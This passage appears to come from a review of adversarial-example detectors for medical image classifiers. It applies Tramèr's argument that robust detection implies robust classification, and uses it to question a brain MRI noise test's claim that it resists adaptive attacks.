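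The argument also works in reverse. A classifier that withstands changes of up to ε/2 can be used to catch misdiagnosed scans altered by up to ε, by rejecting any scan that has an image with a different diagnosis within ε/2. If an altered scan lies within ε of the clean scan, the midpoint between them is within ε/2 of both. The classifier diagnoses that midpoint correctly, so if it misdiagnoses the altered scan, the two diagnoses differ and the scan is rejected. This method also rejects clean scans on which the classifier is not robust.

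The search in step 2 could take an impractical amount of computation, so the proof does not provide a usable classifier, but it does help check whether claims about detectors are plausible. Tramèr argues that a lack of data, rather than of computation, seems to limit robust classifiers, and that nobody knows how to improve them much by spending more computation on each image. A strong claim about detection at ε should therefore be as surprising as the same claim about classification at ε/2.

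Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the best then known. One detector was claimed to be at least 75% accurate on small colour photographs for perturbations with an overall length of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at half that length, 1.45, where the best achieved 30%. The detector of Feinman and colleagues was also among the 12, with an implied accuracy of 43% against the best classifier's 36%. Most of the 14 studies tested only fixed attacks and treated the results as if they covered every attack.

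The best mathematically proven accuracy was 39% for a classifier against perturbations of 4 grey levels and 37% for a detector against perturbations of 8. These similar accuracies suggest that the factor of two in perturbation size is close to what current methods achieve.

### The noise test's claim to resist adaptive attacks

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska say that their noise test for brain MRI resists adaptive attacks because a perturbation that survives random noise is hard to create. In their conclusion, they go further and list "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" among the method's strengths.

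The researchers did not try the noise test against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed to get past it. They used FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool (an iterative method that looks for a small change that flips the diagnosis), and none of the four took the noise test into account. Failure to build an adaptive attack would be evidence that the test is robust only if the researchers had described serious attempts to build one.

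Their own results also weaken the argument. The test missed 9.8% of successful FGSM attacks on brain MRI with the vision transformer, and 18.3% on retinal photographs with ResNet50V2. Some perturbations evidently survive the noise, even when nobody has looked for them. The researchers concede that the method would be weaker against patches pasted onto a scan, but they expect people to notice these.

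Tramèr's check can be applied to the brain MRI result for PGD with ResNet50V2. The detection test wrongly flagged 2.8% of clean scans and missed 1.7% of successful attacks, and the classifier was wrong on about 1% of clean scans. Even if these errors never overlap, the classifier and test together would correctly classify or safely reject 94.5% of scans. If that held for every perturbation up to 0.01, it would imply that a network with no adversarial training could be turned into a classifier at least 94.5% accurate against every change of up to 1.3 grey levels. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska do not claim this. More likely, their attacks were far from the worst case.

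Some brain MRI researchers have begun to use tougher tests. In *Diffusion-Based Feature Denoising and Using NNMF for Robust Brain Tumor Classification*, Al-kharsan and Rajkó (2026) defended a classifier by adding noise to its input features and using a second network to remove it. They tested the system with AutoAttack, a standard suite of several attacks that doesn't require the user to choose step sizes, and they report significantly better robustness. AutoAttack avoids the weak settings that distort many comparisons of BIM and PGD, but it does not replace an attack designed for this particular defence. The test set had only 215 slices, and the data carried no patient identifiers, so slices from one patient may appear in both training and testing.
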